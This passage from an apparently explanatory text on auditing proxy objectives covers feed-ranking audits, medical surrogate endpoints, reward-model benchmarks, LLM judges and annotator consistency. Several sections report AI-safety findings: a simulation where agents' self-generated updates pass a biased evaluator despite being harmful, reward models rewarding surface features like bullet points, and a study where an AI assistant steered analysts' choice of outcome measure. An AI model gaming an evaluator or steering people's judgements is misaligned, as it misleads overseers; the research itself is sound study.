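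### What people say they want to see

Health records provide a reference that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the algorithm. For a social media feed, the most obvious reference is the user's opinion. In 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would repost a tweet, reply to it or spend two minutes on it. If the goal is to show people posts they value, engagement is a proxy for that.

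Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, tested the proxy on 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it when they used Twitter.

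Participants wanted the tweets the algorithm had ranked by engagement only slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much the answers typically vary.) But they wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the recent political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations.

This test is looser than the one on the hospital's patients. Milli and colleagues had no access to the engagement scores, so they couldn't compare political tweets with other tweets that had the same score. Instead, they compared the algorithm's top-ranked tweets with a baseline from the same users' accounts. That is still enough to answer the auditor's question, because users wanted the top-ranked tweets more than the baseline in general, but among political tweets they wanted the top-ranked ones less.

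The other answers suggest what the algorithm was responding to. The tweets it selected expressed more anger than the baseline (by 0.47 standard deviations, and by 0.75 among political tweets), more partisanship and more hostility to the reader's political opponents. After reading them, participants felt worse about those opponents. They also reported feeling slightly happier, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had predicted the increase in happiness but not the other three changes in mood.

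The audit shows that engagement and survey answers can differ, so a platform can't treat engagement as evidence that users endorse what they see. The audit can't settle which measure better reflects users' preferences. Economists often trust what people do over what they say, since survey answers may not predict behaviour and may reflect what respondents think the researcher wants. On that view, the survey is the poorer measure and engagement reveals users' real preferences, which would favour the ranked feed, since experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with it.

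Stated preference is also an imperfect objective. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's stated preferences and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. There may have been few civil posts from opponents to include, since there were only about twenty tweets to choose from and half of them had been selected for engagement.

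A later audit used a different reference, the personal values that users reported, such as caring or tradition. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024 and compared their reported values with those that a language model identified in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.302 on a scale from −1 to 1. The values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated negatively with the users' own (−0.150). The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

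The researchers suggest that people reply to posts they object to, and that the algorithm learns to show more of those posts. Replies matched Democrats' stated values less well than likes did, and X may weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs a causal test. Their reference, people's stated values, is also further from the experience of reading a feed than the question Milli's participants answered, because someone can value tradition without wanting to read about it on X.

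### When the reference measure is wrong

All these audits depend on a reference that has errors of its own. Let *b*(*s*, *g*) be its average error among cases in group *g* with score *s*. Then

E[reference | *s*, *g*] = E[goal | *s*, *g*] + *b*(*s*, *g*)

where the goal stands for what a perfect measurement would record. When the auditor subtracts one group's average from another's, she gets the true difference plus the difference between the errors. An equal error in both groups cancels out. An unequal one remains, however many cases she collects.

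Polite answers can bias the results more for one group than the other, even when politeness is equally common in both. Suppose a fifth of the customers with unsolved problems in the help-desk table said all was well. The true rates of solved problems at a score of 90 would then be about 81% for simple faults and 44% for complicated ones, instead of 85% and 55%. The error is larger for complicated faults because more of those customers have unsolved problems, so the survey understates the gap between the groups. Calling 20,000 customers in each group would reduce the margin of error from 8.5 points to less than 1, but it would not correct this bias.

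A simulation in Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, shows how little a large sample helps. It concerns AI agents that propose changes to their own instructions or tools, and an evaluator that decides which changes to keep. In each of 3,000 simulated campaigns, an agent proposed ten changes, each equally likely to be harmful or beneficial. A harmful change lowered the true score by 0.10, but the evaluator overstated every change by 0.25, so the harmful ones looked like improvements of 0.15 and cleared the pass mark of 0.05. A rule that trusted the evaluator accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 campaigns. It made no difference whether the rule used 5,000 observations per change or 80,000. (In about three campaigns out of 3,000, one would expect none of the ten changes to be harmful.)

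When a second sample measured the evaluator's error against a reference, the corrected rule accepted no harmful changes. But the simulation uses invented data in which the reference is correct by assumption. Lonkar notes that the statistical guarantee holds only relative to the reference procedure and can't show that this procedure measures the real goal.

A sound measure can also be applied to an unrepresentative sample. Milli's participants were recruited from an online site for paid tasks and agreed to install a browser extension. About 53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. Answering questions about some twenty tweets may also have tired them. Epstein's sample partly addresses the problem of representativeness because it matched national quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, but its participants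 also had to install an extension. The manufacturer's national data likewise partly address this problem for the study of a single hospital.

The usual response to a doubtful reference is to use several whose errors have different causes. A doctor's readiness to diagnose someone can distort a count of chronic conditions, but it affects a blood test much less, and Obermeyer and colleagues repeated their comparison with laboratory tests and vital signs. At the same risk score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure (systolic pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher), kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. It also helps to ask in which direction an error would bias the result. If Black patients received less care, doctors probably missed more of their illnesses, which would make the measured gap too small.

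Milli and her co-authors checked some of their findings by having GPT-4, a language model, judge the tweets' emotions and politics. Its answers broadly agreed with the readers'. This supports the claim that the algorithm promoted angry tweets, but the claim that people didn't want them rests on the survey alone.

For a help desk, blinded human review is a natural second reference. Two experienced engineers could read each conversation with the score, the closure record and the customer's telephone answer removed, and judge separately whether the advice would have fixed the fault. They won't be swayed by politeness towards the assistant, though they may trust a plausible solution that fails on the customer's machine. They also can't be blinded to whether the fault was complicated, because the conversation makes that obvious. Repeat complaints are a third reference, but they miss customers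 who have given up.

The company should settle these choices before it sees the results, because otherwise an auditor can keep changing the reference until the objective passes. Lonkar recommends fixing the reference procedure, scoring guide, blinding and sampling method in advance, and reporting how often human reviewers disagree. People are easily led even when they have no wish to cheat. Zhang and Coston cite a study by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI assistant had been randomly instructed to favour.

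Finally, the auditor can calculate how wrong the reference would have to be to account for the whole difference. At a score of 90, 85% of customers with simple faults and 55% of those with complicated faults said their problems were solved. If the true rate were 55% for both groups, two-thirds of the customers whose simple faults remained would have to have wrongly reported them as solved, and no customer with a complicated fault could have made that error. The company could check for that much false reporting by having the engineers review a few dozen of the simple tickets that customers reported as solved.

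## Does meeting the objective predict the outcome that is wanted?

A calibration audit uses reference measures that an auditor can collect within days or weeks, but the outcome people want often comes much later. The help-desk company cares about solved problems partly because satisfied customers renew their contracts at the end of the year. It can't wait a year to judge each new version of the assistant, so it counts closed tickets and hopes that versions that close more tickets will also keep more customers. If they do, the count has predictive validity for renewals.

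### Customers and experiments

The company could start with last year's records. Suppose 90% of the customers whose tickets all closed renewed their contracts, compared with 70% of the others. That 20-point gap helps predict which customers will leave. But to choose between two versions of the assistant, the company needs to know whether closing more tickets raises renewals, and the gap doesn't show that. Customers whose faults are easy to fix get their tickets closed, and they have little reason to leave anyway. If a new version closes the difficult tickets without solving them, the customers who filed them will be as unhappy as before.

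Past experiments are better evidence. Suppose that each time the company changed the assistant, it gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its customers and compared the two halves again a year later. Both halves would have had about the same mix of easy and difficult faults, so any difference between them, apart from chance, would have been due to the change.

| Change to the assistant | Effect on closures (percentage points) | Effect on renewals (percentage points) |
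|---|---|---|
| Clearer questions | +2 | +0.5 |
| Better search of the manuals | +4 | +1.1 |
| Access to order history | +6 | +1.4 |
| Step-by-step repair guides | +8 | +2.1 |
| A stronger language model | +10 | +2.4 |

Each extra point of closures was associated with about a quarter of a point of renewals. If a sixth change raises closures by 5 points, the company can expect renewals to rise by about 1.3 points. This forecast depends on how consistently the effects on closures and renewals matched across experiments, and each experiment is only one data point, however many customers took part.

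### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long dealt with this problem. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that stands in for how patients feel or how long they live. It lets a trial finish sooner and with fewer patients.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die than other survivors, and many prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. The investigators first gave patients a drug to see whether it suppressed their extra beats, then randomly assigned those who responded to continue the drug or take a placebo. The drugs had therefore met the surrogate objective, suppressing extra beats, in everyone who was randomised.

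Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs had suppressed the extra beats, yet 43 patients taking them died of arrhythmia, compared with 16 on placebo. Extra beats predicted death among untreated patients, but suppressing them with these drugs made death more likely.

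The statistician Ross Prentice had published a stricter standard in 1989. Let *Z* be the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true outcome. Textbooks usually present his standard as four criteria:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true outcome.
3. The surrogate is associated with the true outcome.
4. P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*), which means that once someone knows a patient's surrogate value, knowing the treatment tells them nothing more about the outcome.

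The fourth criterion rules out a drug that also affects patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Suppose a drug raises a surrogate by 10 points and each point is worth 0.5 units of health, but the drug also does direct harm that costs 8 units. The net effect is

(10 × 0.5) − 8 = −3

Untreated patients average 50 points on the surrogate and 25 units of health. Treated patients average 60 points, which would correspond to 30 units of health without the treatment's direct harm, but with it they average only 22. Within either group, a patient with 10 more points is 5 units healthier, so a researcher who looked at one group at a time would find the surrogate convincing. Yet the treatment raises the surrogate and lowers health, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. The surrogate fails the fourth criterion because an untreated patient with 60 points has 30 units of health and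 a treated patient with the same score has only 22.

In 2013, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described two other ways the paradox can arise. The surrogate and the outcome may share a cause, as closures and renewals do when both depend on how easy the fault is to fix. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate mainly in people whose outcome won't change as a result. For example, an assistant might close many more tickets for customers who would have renewed anyway and slightly fewer for those who were about to leave. Total closures would rise and renewals would fall, even if every closure helped the customer who got it.

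Prentice's fourth criterion is hard to apply. Researchers have to measure the true outcome to test it, and a trial of modest size can easily miss a direct harm. A surrogate that meets the criterion for one drug may also fail it for the next. In 2000, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues proposed a method that combines many trials. For each trial *i*, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, *αᵢ*, and its effect on the true outcome, *βᵢ*. They then fit a line:

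*βᵢ* = *γ₀* + *γ₁αᵢ* + *εᵢ*

The trial-level *R*² is the share of the variation in *βᵢ* that the line explains. Researchers report it separately from the association between surrogate and outcome among individual patients, because one can be strong when the other is weak. The help-desk table is a small example of the method, with *γ₁* = 0.24 and *γ₀* close to zero.

A surrogate can fail Prentice's test and still be useful under this method. If every drug in a class did the same direct harm as the one above, the trials would lie on a line with *γ₀* = −8 and *γ₁* = 0.5. Doctors could predict the outcome exactly, and a drug in this class would have to raise the surrogate by more than 16 points to do any good. The surrogate is misleading when the direct harm varies from drug to drug and nobody knows how large it is for a new drug.

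Regulators accept many surrogates without this kind of evidence. In 2024, Wallach, Yoon and colleagues examined 37 surrogate markers that the US Food and Drug Administration lists for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 (59%), they found no suitable meta-analysis of trials relating the marker to patients' outcomes, though those markers may still predict those outcomes.

### Metrics in online experiments

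Internet companies can run far more experiments than hospitals, but they make the same mistake. In 2012, Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft described a fault in an experiment that made the search engine Bing show some users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and clicked on more advertisements when the ordinary results were so bad. Both were among Bing's main measures of success, so anyone who followed them would have kept the fault.

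The researchers solved the problem by splitting the metric into parts:

queries per user = sessions per user × queries per session

Worse search results can raise the total number of queries during a short experiment. Suppose a Bing user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, for a total of 20. Poor results raise queries per session to 2.2, and the total becomes 22. If the user then grows tired of Bing and comes back only 8 times a month, the total falls to 17.6, but a two-week experiment ends before that happens. More queries per session usually means that people are struggling. Kohavi and his colleagues therefore recommended sessions per user as the better guide, since it rises when people choose to return.

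Sessions per user has a drawback, which is that few changes move it enough to be detected in a short experiment. A metric that agrees closely with the long-term outcome can be useless if it is too noisy, and a sensitive metric may mislead. Tripuraneni and colleagues proposed a way to weigh the two qualities in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023). For a single proxy, the quantity that matters is the correlation between the proxy effect an experimenter will observe and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

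quality = *ρ* × √(*σ*² / (*σ*² + *ν*²))

Here *ρ* is the correlation across experiments between the true effects on the proxy and the true effects on the outcome, *σ*² is the variance of the true proxy effects across experiments, and *ν*² is the variance of the noise in the new experiment.

Suppose the help-desk company is choosing between a telephone survey and its count of closures. The survey correlates strongly with renewals (*ρ* = 0.9), but few customers answer, so the noise variance is three times *σ*². Closures correlate less strongly (*ρ* = 0.6), but every ticket is counted, so the noise variance is only a quarter of *σ*². The survey's quality is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and that of closures is about 0.54, so the company should use closures. With twenty times as many customers in the experiment, the noise variances fall to a twentieth and the survey becomes the better choice, with a quality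 of 0.84 against 0.60 for closures. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment as well as on the goal.

Tripuraneni and colleagues also combine several proxies into a weighted score. Before choosing the weights, they remove the noise from the results of past experiments, because the same people supply the measurements of both the proxies and the outcome. If one half of an experiment happens to contain more customers with easy faults, closures and renewals will both look higher there even when the change did nothing. Over many small experiments, such accidents produce a correlation between the measured effects that only reflects how closures and renewals correlate across customers. The combined proxies compared favourably with several simpler choices on a large collection of experiments from a commercial recommendation system.

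### Do better reward models train better language models?

Developers face the same choice when they pick a reward model. The usual test is accuracy on a benchmark. Each prompt comes with one good answer and one or more worse ones, and accuracy is how often the reward model scores the good answer highest. Developers want a better language model after training, but checking for that directly requires training runs, each of which took two days on 16 specialised processors in one of the comparisons below. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the model trained with it.

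Several groups have run the direct test by training the same language model with different reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) used this test to introduce the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) and *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang et al., 2025) used it to test their own benchmarks. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) made further comparisons.

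| Study | Reward models | Training method | Judge of the trained models | Correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 12,190 votes by the public | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine standard tests | 0.72 (calculated from their published scores) |
| Huo and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Win rates against the starting model | Above 0.8 on each quality measured |
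| Lai and colleagues | About 7 | Reinforcement learning | Eight standard tests | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | RLOO | Another reward model | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

PPO and RLOO are forms of reinforcement learning, so the reward model keeps scoring new answers throughout training. In DPO as Frick's team used it, the reward model ranked a fixed set of answers once, and the language model then learned from pairs of better and worse ones. The language model therefore had less opportunity to find answers that the reward model scores too highly.

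Frick and colleagues came closest to measuring what developers want. They put their nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models without knowing which wrote them. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original model before training, although the differences were within the margin of error. One reward model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) produced a better result than a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family. Scores on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes, but the researchers had chosen popular, high-scoring reward models, and a correlation among the best few can differ greatly from one across the whole range.

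With nine reward models, the usual 95% confidence interval for their figure of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers had also compared many metrics across many kinds of prompt, and the highest of many correlations is likely to be lower in a second experiment. The benchmark's human preferences also came from Chatbot Arena, so a fondness for a certain style could raise both the benchmark score and the final votes. When the researchers adjusted the votes for style, the correlations with the human preference scores fell slightly, but the correlations with a separate set of scores, based on whether answers were correct, didn't change.

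Huo and colleagues found the strongest relation, but they tested it on ten very similar reward models, all built from two language models and trained on 50,000 to 400,000 examples. More data may well improve both the benchmark score and the trained model, just as a trial of one drug at several doses may show a neat relation between surrogate and outcome. A developer choosing between reward models from different companies can't rely on that relation.

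Results from Malik and colleagues show how much the correlation between benchmark score and outcome can depend on which reward models are included. They first tested a simpler use, in which a language model writes 16 answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. They then ran PPO with 17 reward models, three of which they had deliberately made bad by training them on preferences with reversed labels. The correlation between benchmark score and final quality was about 0.72 across all 17, but about −0.72 without the three bad ones. The benchmark can therefore help a developer avoid a terrible reward model, but among the other 14, a higher score tended to go with a worse result.

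Most of that reversal comes from a mismatch between the reward model and the language model being trained. The language model, Tulu, started with an average of 54.1 on the nine tests. Reward models built on Tulu and trained on similar prompts raised that average to about 60, whether their benchmark score was 50 or 68. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, was built on a different model, Llama, and raised Tulu's average only to 54.5. Yet of the 17 reward models, it was the best at picking the top answer out of 16. Its benchmark score was a valid guide to how well it picked answers but a misleading one to how well it trained Tulu, as Messick would have expected. The reported results come from the best checkpoint in each training run, which may also have hidden some differences between the good reward models.

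Lai and colleagues first compared two reward models that explain their judgements in words. The two had nearly identical accuracy on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7% on the first). Training with one steadily improved a language model, while training with the other made it collapse, even though the reward rose throughout in both cases. The researchers suspected that the second reward model often picked the right answer for the wrong reason. They give the example of a reward model that prefers a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but does so because the reply has bullet points. A language model trained with that reward model may learn to use more bullet points without becoming more sympathetic.

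To measure this, they had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, write reference explanations and check the reward models' reasons against them. On the first benchmark, the reward model that caused the collapse gave faulty reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other reward model. A score that counted a choice only if both the answer and the reason were right had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the trained models, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

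That contrast depends heavily on the one collapse. Lai and colleagues list full results for six other reward models, and among these the correlation between ordinary accuracy and final quality ranges from about 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the benchmark. On the first benchmark, the score that includes reasons still does somewhat better (0.90 compared with 0.81). A developer would most like to know which reward model will ruin a training run. Flagging those rare models may be the score's main advantage, but a single collapse isn't enough evidence to establish that.

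Shang and colleagues suggest that a reward model's accuracy predicts so little because it counts every wrong ranking as equally bad, while some errors affect training more than others. If a reward model gives a wrong score to an answer that the language model almost never writes, the error has hardly any effect. It also usually doesn't matter how far below average a poor answer scores, because training moves the model away from that answer anyway.

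Some reward errors even help training. In a small simulation, the researchers gave the best answer a reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all the others −1. At the start, the language model was more likely to write the mediocre answer. When it trained on these correct rewards, it first concentrated on the mediocre answer and stayed there for a long time. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, the model moved straight to the best one. An accuracy benchmark would have counted this helpful change as an error.

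They then adjusted the accuracy score to ignore one common kind of harmless error. The new score usually predicted training results better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4. The judge in the main experiment was itself a reward model, so these figures describe how well one reward model's accuracy predicts another's judgments. They saw similar patterns with a GPT model as the judge. If they are right, a reward model's value depends on the language model it is used to train, as Malik's mismatched pairs also suggest, and no single benchmark score can predict how well it will work with every language model.

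A model's reward during training is no more reliable as a predictor. *CircuitLens* (2026) compared ways of choosing mathematics problems to train on, and found a correlation of −0.18 between a model's training reward and its later accuracy on standard tests. The method with the lowest reward (0.265) had the highest score on one of those tests. But each method chose different problems, and a model that trains on harder problems will get less reward however much it learns. The comparison shows that training reward is a poor basis for choosing between sets of problems, but it provides little evidence about runs that use the same set.

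### Late outcomes, few experiments and new changes

The company has to wait a year to learn how each experiment affected renewals. By then it may have replaced the assistant, and its customers' expectations may have changed. It can at least keep tracking the customers from each experiment after making its decision, which many companies don't do.

The small number of experiments is a larger difficulty. Five real experiments would seldom show as neat a pattern as those in the help-desk table. If the correlation between their effects on closures and their effects on renewals were 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.28 to 0.99, so the company couldn't rule out that the two were unrelated.

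*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) shows how much data a better proxy can require. The researchers had the answers of 4,364 language models to 21,065 benchmark questions and wanted to rank the models by helpfulness. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the ordinary average score had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the helpfulness ranking. They then learned a weight for each question from smaller models, which raised the correlation to 0.71. This took around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, although 20 models would have been enough if they had known in advance which ones to use.

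A reward model, rather than people, produced the helpfulness ranking. When the researchers used a different reward model, the weighted score reached a correlation of only 0.33 with the ranking. They also compared existing models with one another, which is closer to an observational study than to an experiment, so a developer who changes a model to do better on the heavily weighted questions may not make it more helpful.

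Even a large set of past experiments covers only the kinds of change people have already tried. All five changes in the help-desk table improved the assistant's advice. Suppose the company now closes tickets after one day of silence instead of three. Closures rise by 12 points, and the line fitted to the old experiments predicts that renewals will rise by about 2.9. Instead they fall by 2, because customers who were still trying the advice find their tickets closed. Running more experiments that improved the advice would have made the company more confident in the wrong forecast.

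An auditor should therefore ask how a new change raises the proxy, and whether any past experiment raised it in the same way. If none did, the company should wait to see whether at least some customers renew before it trusts the count. This matters more when a system is trained to maximise the proxy, because training can find ways to raise it that nobody has tried.

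## Where does the variation in the scores come from?

If a score only loosely predicts renewals, it probably reflects things other than solved problems. Variance analysis can show an auditor what some of those things are and how much they affect the score.

Accountants use the same term for comparing results with a plan. Suppose the help desk expected 10,000 tickets in March and planned to close 90% of them, or 9,000, but only 9,600 arrived and the assistant closed 87.5%, or 8,400. An accountant would attribute 360 of the 600-closure shortfall to the 400 tickets that never arrived, and 240 to the lower closure rate. This is an analysis of performance, because the accountant assumes that closures are the right thing to count.

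*Variance* is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and variance analysis splits it by cause. Scores are more valid when more of their variance comes from the intended goal.

### One mark with four causes

Suppose company staff read the assistant's conversations and mark each one out of 100 for how well it solved the customer's problem. The marks have a variance of 100. Of this, 40 comes from how well the assistant solved the problem and 35 from the difficulty of the ticket, because conversations about difficult faults are long and messy, and staff mark them down even when the advice works. Another 15 comes from some staff being stricter than others, and 10 is noise, since the same person would give a slightly different mark on another day.

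If the four parts are independent, the mark and the goal have only the first 40 units in common, so their correlation is

40 / (√100 × √40) = √0.40 ≈ 0.63

Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced generalizability theory in 1963. Brennan's *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* describes it as a way to disentangle several sources of error, which older test theory combined into a single term. Each source, such as raters, tasks or occasions, is called a *facet*, and researchers collect data in which the facets vary separately. At the help desk, several people would mark the same conversations, and each would mark some of them twice. Differences between one person's two marks would show the noise, and differences between people would show the effect of the raters.

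The remaining 75 units are stable differences between conversations. Of these, 40 come from whether the problem was solved and 35 from how difficult it was. Repeated marking can't separate the two, because both stay the same however often staff reread a conversation. To separate them, the company needs outside information, such as an engineer's rating of each fault's difficulty and a reference measure of whether the advice worked.

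Reliability is the share of variance that would repeat in a new set of measurements. Here it is 0.75 if a different person does the marking. Reliability limits validity, because a mark's correlation with any outcome can't exceed the square root of the mark's reliability, or about 0.87 here. The mark would reach that limit only if all 75 stable units of variance came from whether the problem was solved. The company can raise reliability by assigning each conversation its own random group of markers and averaging their marks.

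| Raters per conversation | Total variance | Reliability | Correlation with solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 75.5 | 0.99 | 0.73 |

With 50 raters the marks are almost perfectly reliable, but nearly half of their variance still comes from ticket difficulty.

The calculation becomes harder if the parts vary together, as solving and ease probably do, since the assistant is likely to solve easy tickets more often. If they have a covariance of 10 units, the total variance rises to 120 and the correlation to 50 / √(40 × 120), or about 0.72, even though the raters are no better at recognising a solved problem. The auditor can't assign the 20 extra units to either cause without an assumption about which one produced them.

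### Human raters and AI judges

Differences in raters' strictness can account for much of the variation in real ratings. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models used in second-language education, attributes 27–33% of the variance in practitioners' ratings to how strict each rater was. The researchers took the other 67–73% as evidence that the raters recognised a common underlying quality. But that share also includes error, so their calculation can't show how much of it was quality.

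Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and these models also score inconsistently. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 50 rounds of scoring by two GPT models on 29 questions. Differences between questions made up 55.3% of the variance, and differences between repeated scores for the same question made up the other 44.7%. The paper attributes the larger share to real differences in quality. But a judge that consistently scores long answers higher would also produce stable differences between questions, just as ticket difficulty does in the help-desk marks.

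Unlike a manager comparing conversations, a developer comparing assistants can give them all the same tickets, so that ticket difficulty affects them alike and drops out of the comparison. A judge's preference for a particular system can still distort the results. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured the size of this effect using 350,000 judgments from nine AI judges on 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations). Each judge scored each answer three times.

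On two popular benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, only 4.1–4.5% of the variance came from differences between systems. This is less alarming than it sounds, since averaging over many questions removes much of the rest. But more questions can't remove the judge's preferences. As the number of questions grows, the reliability of a comparison by one judge approaches

*σ²ₛ* / (*σ²ₛ* + *σ²ₛⱼ*)

where *σ²ₛ* is the variance between systems and *σ²ₛⱼ* is the variance due to individual judges favouring individual systems. For MT-Bench this ceiling was 0.60, so for every 60 units of real difference between systems there were 40 that depended on the choice of judge. It rose to 0.80 when Anand left out three judges, one of them deliberately weak. The benchmark's reliability therefore depends on which judges people are willing to use, and Anand found no published work that states this.

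Changing the method of judging helped more than adding judges. When the judges compared two answers directly instead of scoring each one, the ceiling rose to 0.986. But a system then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so developers have to run every comparison in both orders. The service that ran the judges was also storing their replies, and at first 99.8% of repeated requests returned an exact copy of an earlier reply. An auditor who missed this fault would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

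All of these figures concern reliability. If every judge preferred long answers, systems that write at length would score higher with all of them, and this would appear in the analysis as a real difference between systems. Anand raised the systems' share of the variance to 16.6% by selecting the questions on which their scores differed most. Selecting questions this way makes systems easier to tell apart, but it could also favour questions where the judges' shared bias has the most effect.

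### Do preference ratings express preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using a reward model built on people's judgements. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research to argue that some of those judgements express no stable preference. In 1964, Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. People often answer survey questions out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering "I don't know" as an option can change the results dramatically.

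The paper calls an answer with no opinion behind it a *non-attitude*. A *constructed preference* is an opinion formed on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so it contains some information but may change with the wording. A *measurement artifact* results from a failure of the task, such as the annotator misreading it. The rest are genuine preferences, which can be more or less settled.

To tell these apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether an annotator gives consistent ratings to the same item on different occasions, to the same content in different words, to the same answers in a different order, and to several items that involve the same value. They tried the first two checks on existing data.

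In PRISM, a collection of ratings of AI answers, researchers found 683 pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (20%). In 44 of those 136 pairs, the prompt, answer and model were identical. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 (57%) as non-attitudes. For example, one annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, including ratings of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model.

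The 57% is a share of only the inconsistent repeats, so it doesn't mean that most annotations are non-attitudes. The classification also depends partly on the content, because the paper defines a non-attitude as occurring when the content gives people no plausible basis for a preference. Unsurprisingly, every inconsistent rating of generic content ended up in that category.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. In each of 281 comparisons, the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the comparisons. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

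The more inconsistent half of the annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency pushes the average towards leniency, so collecting more ratings won't cancel out the bias. Part of the link may come from the scale, because someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

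A rival view, common in research on pluralistic alignment, is that disagreement between annotators reflects real differences in values. Suppose Ana and Ben each rate an answer twice. If Ana gives it 80 both times and Ben gives it 20 both times, their disagreement is stable, and the average of 50 describes neither opinion. If Ana gives it 80 and then 20, while Ben gives it 20 and then 80, neither has a stable opinion. The first round of ratings is the same in both cases. Widely used preference datasets seldom include repeat ratings by the same person, so they can't show how much of the disagreement is stable.

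Even a stable disagreement may come from annotators understanding the question differently rather than from different values. Ana may take "helpful" to mean informative while Ben takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each will answer consistently. Repeating the question won't expose this, so researchers have to interview annotators or compare how different groups answer related questions. (Developers of written specifications look for similar ambiguities where AI models disagree.) If Ana and Ben want different things, the developer could train a model that adapts to each of them, but if they understand the question differently, the developer should rewrite the question.

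Inattention is a simpler explanation for some of the results. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. Inattention is therefore unlikely to explain all of them, though it could easily explain the three ratings of a greeting. Other critics would keep the unstable ratings and model them statistically. Someone who prefers answer A to answer B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a reward model can usefully learn. The researchers accept this for constructed preferences, but a reward model shouldn't learn differences that arise only from the wording or the order of the answers.

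### Traits and methods

Consistent ratings can still measure the wrong quality. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the *multitrait-multimethod matrix* to detect this. Researchers measure several qualities by several methods and compare all the correlations. For example, customers and engineers could both rate whether the assistant solved the problem and how pleasant it was.

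| | Solved (customers) | Pleasant (customers) | Solved (engineers) | Pleasant (engineers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved (customers) | 0.80 | | | |
| Pleasant (customers) | 0.70 | 0.85 | | |
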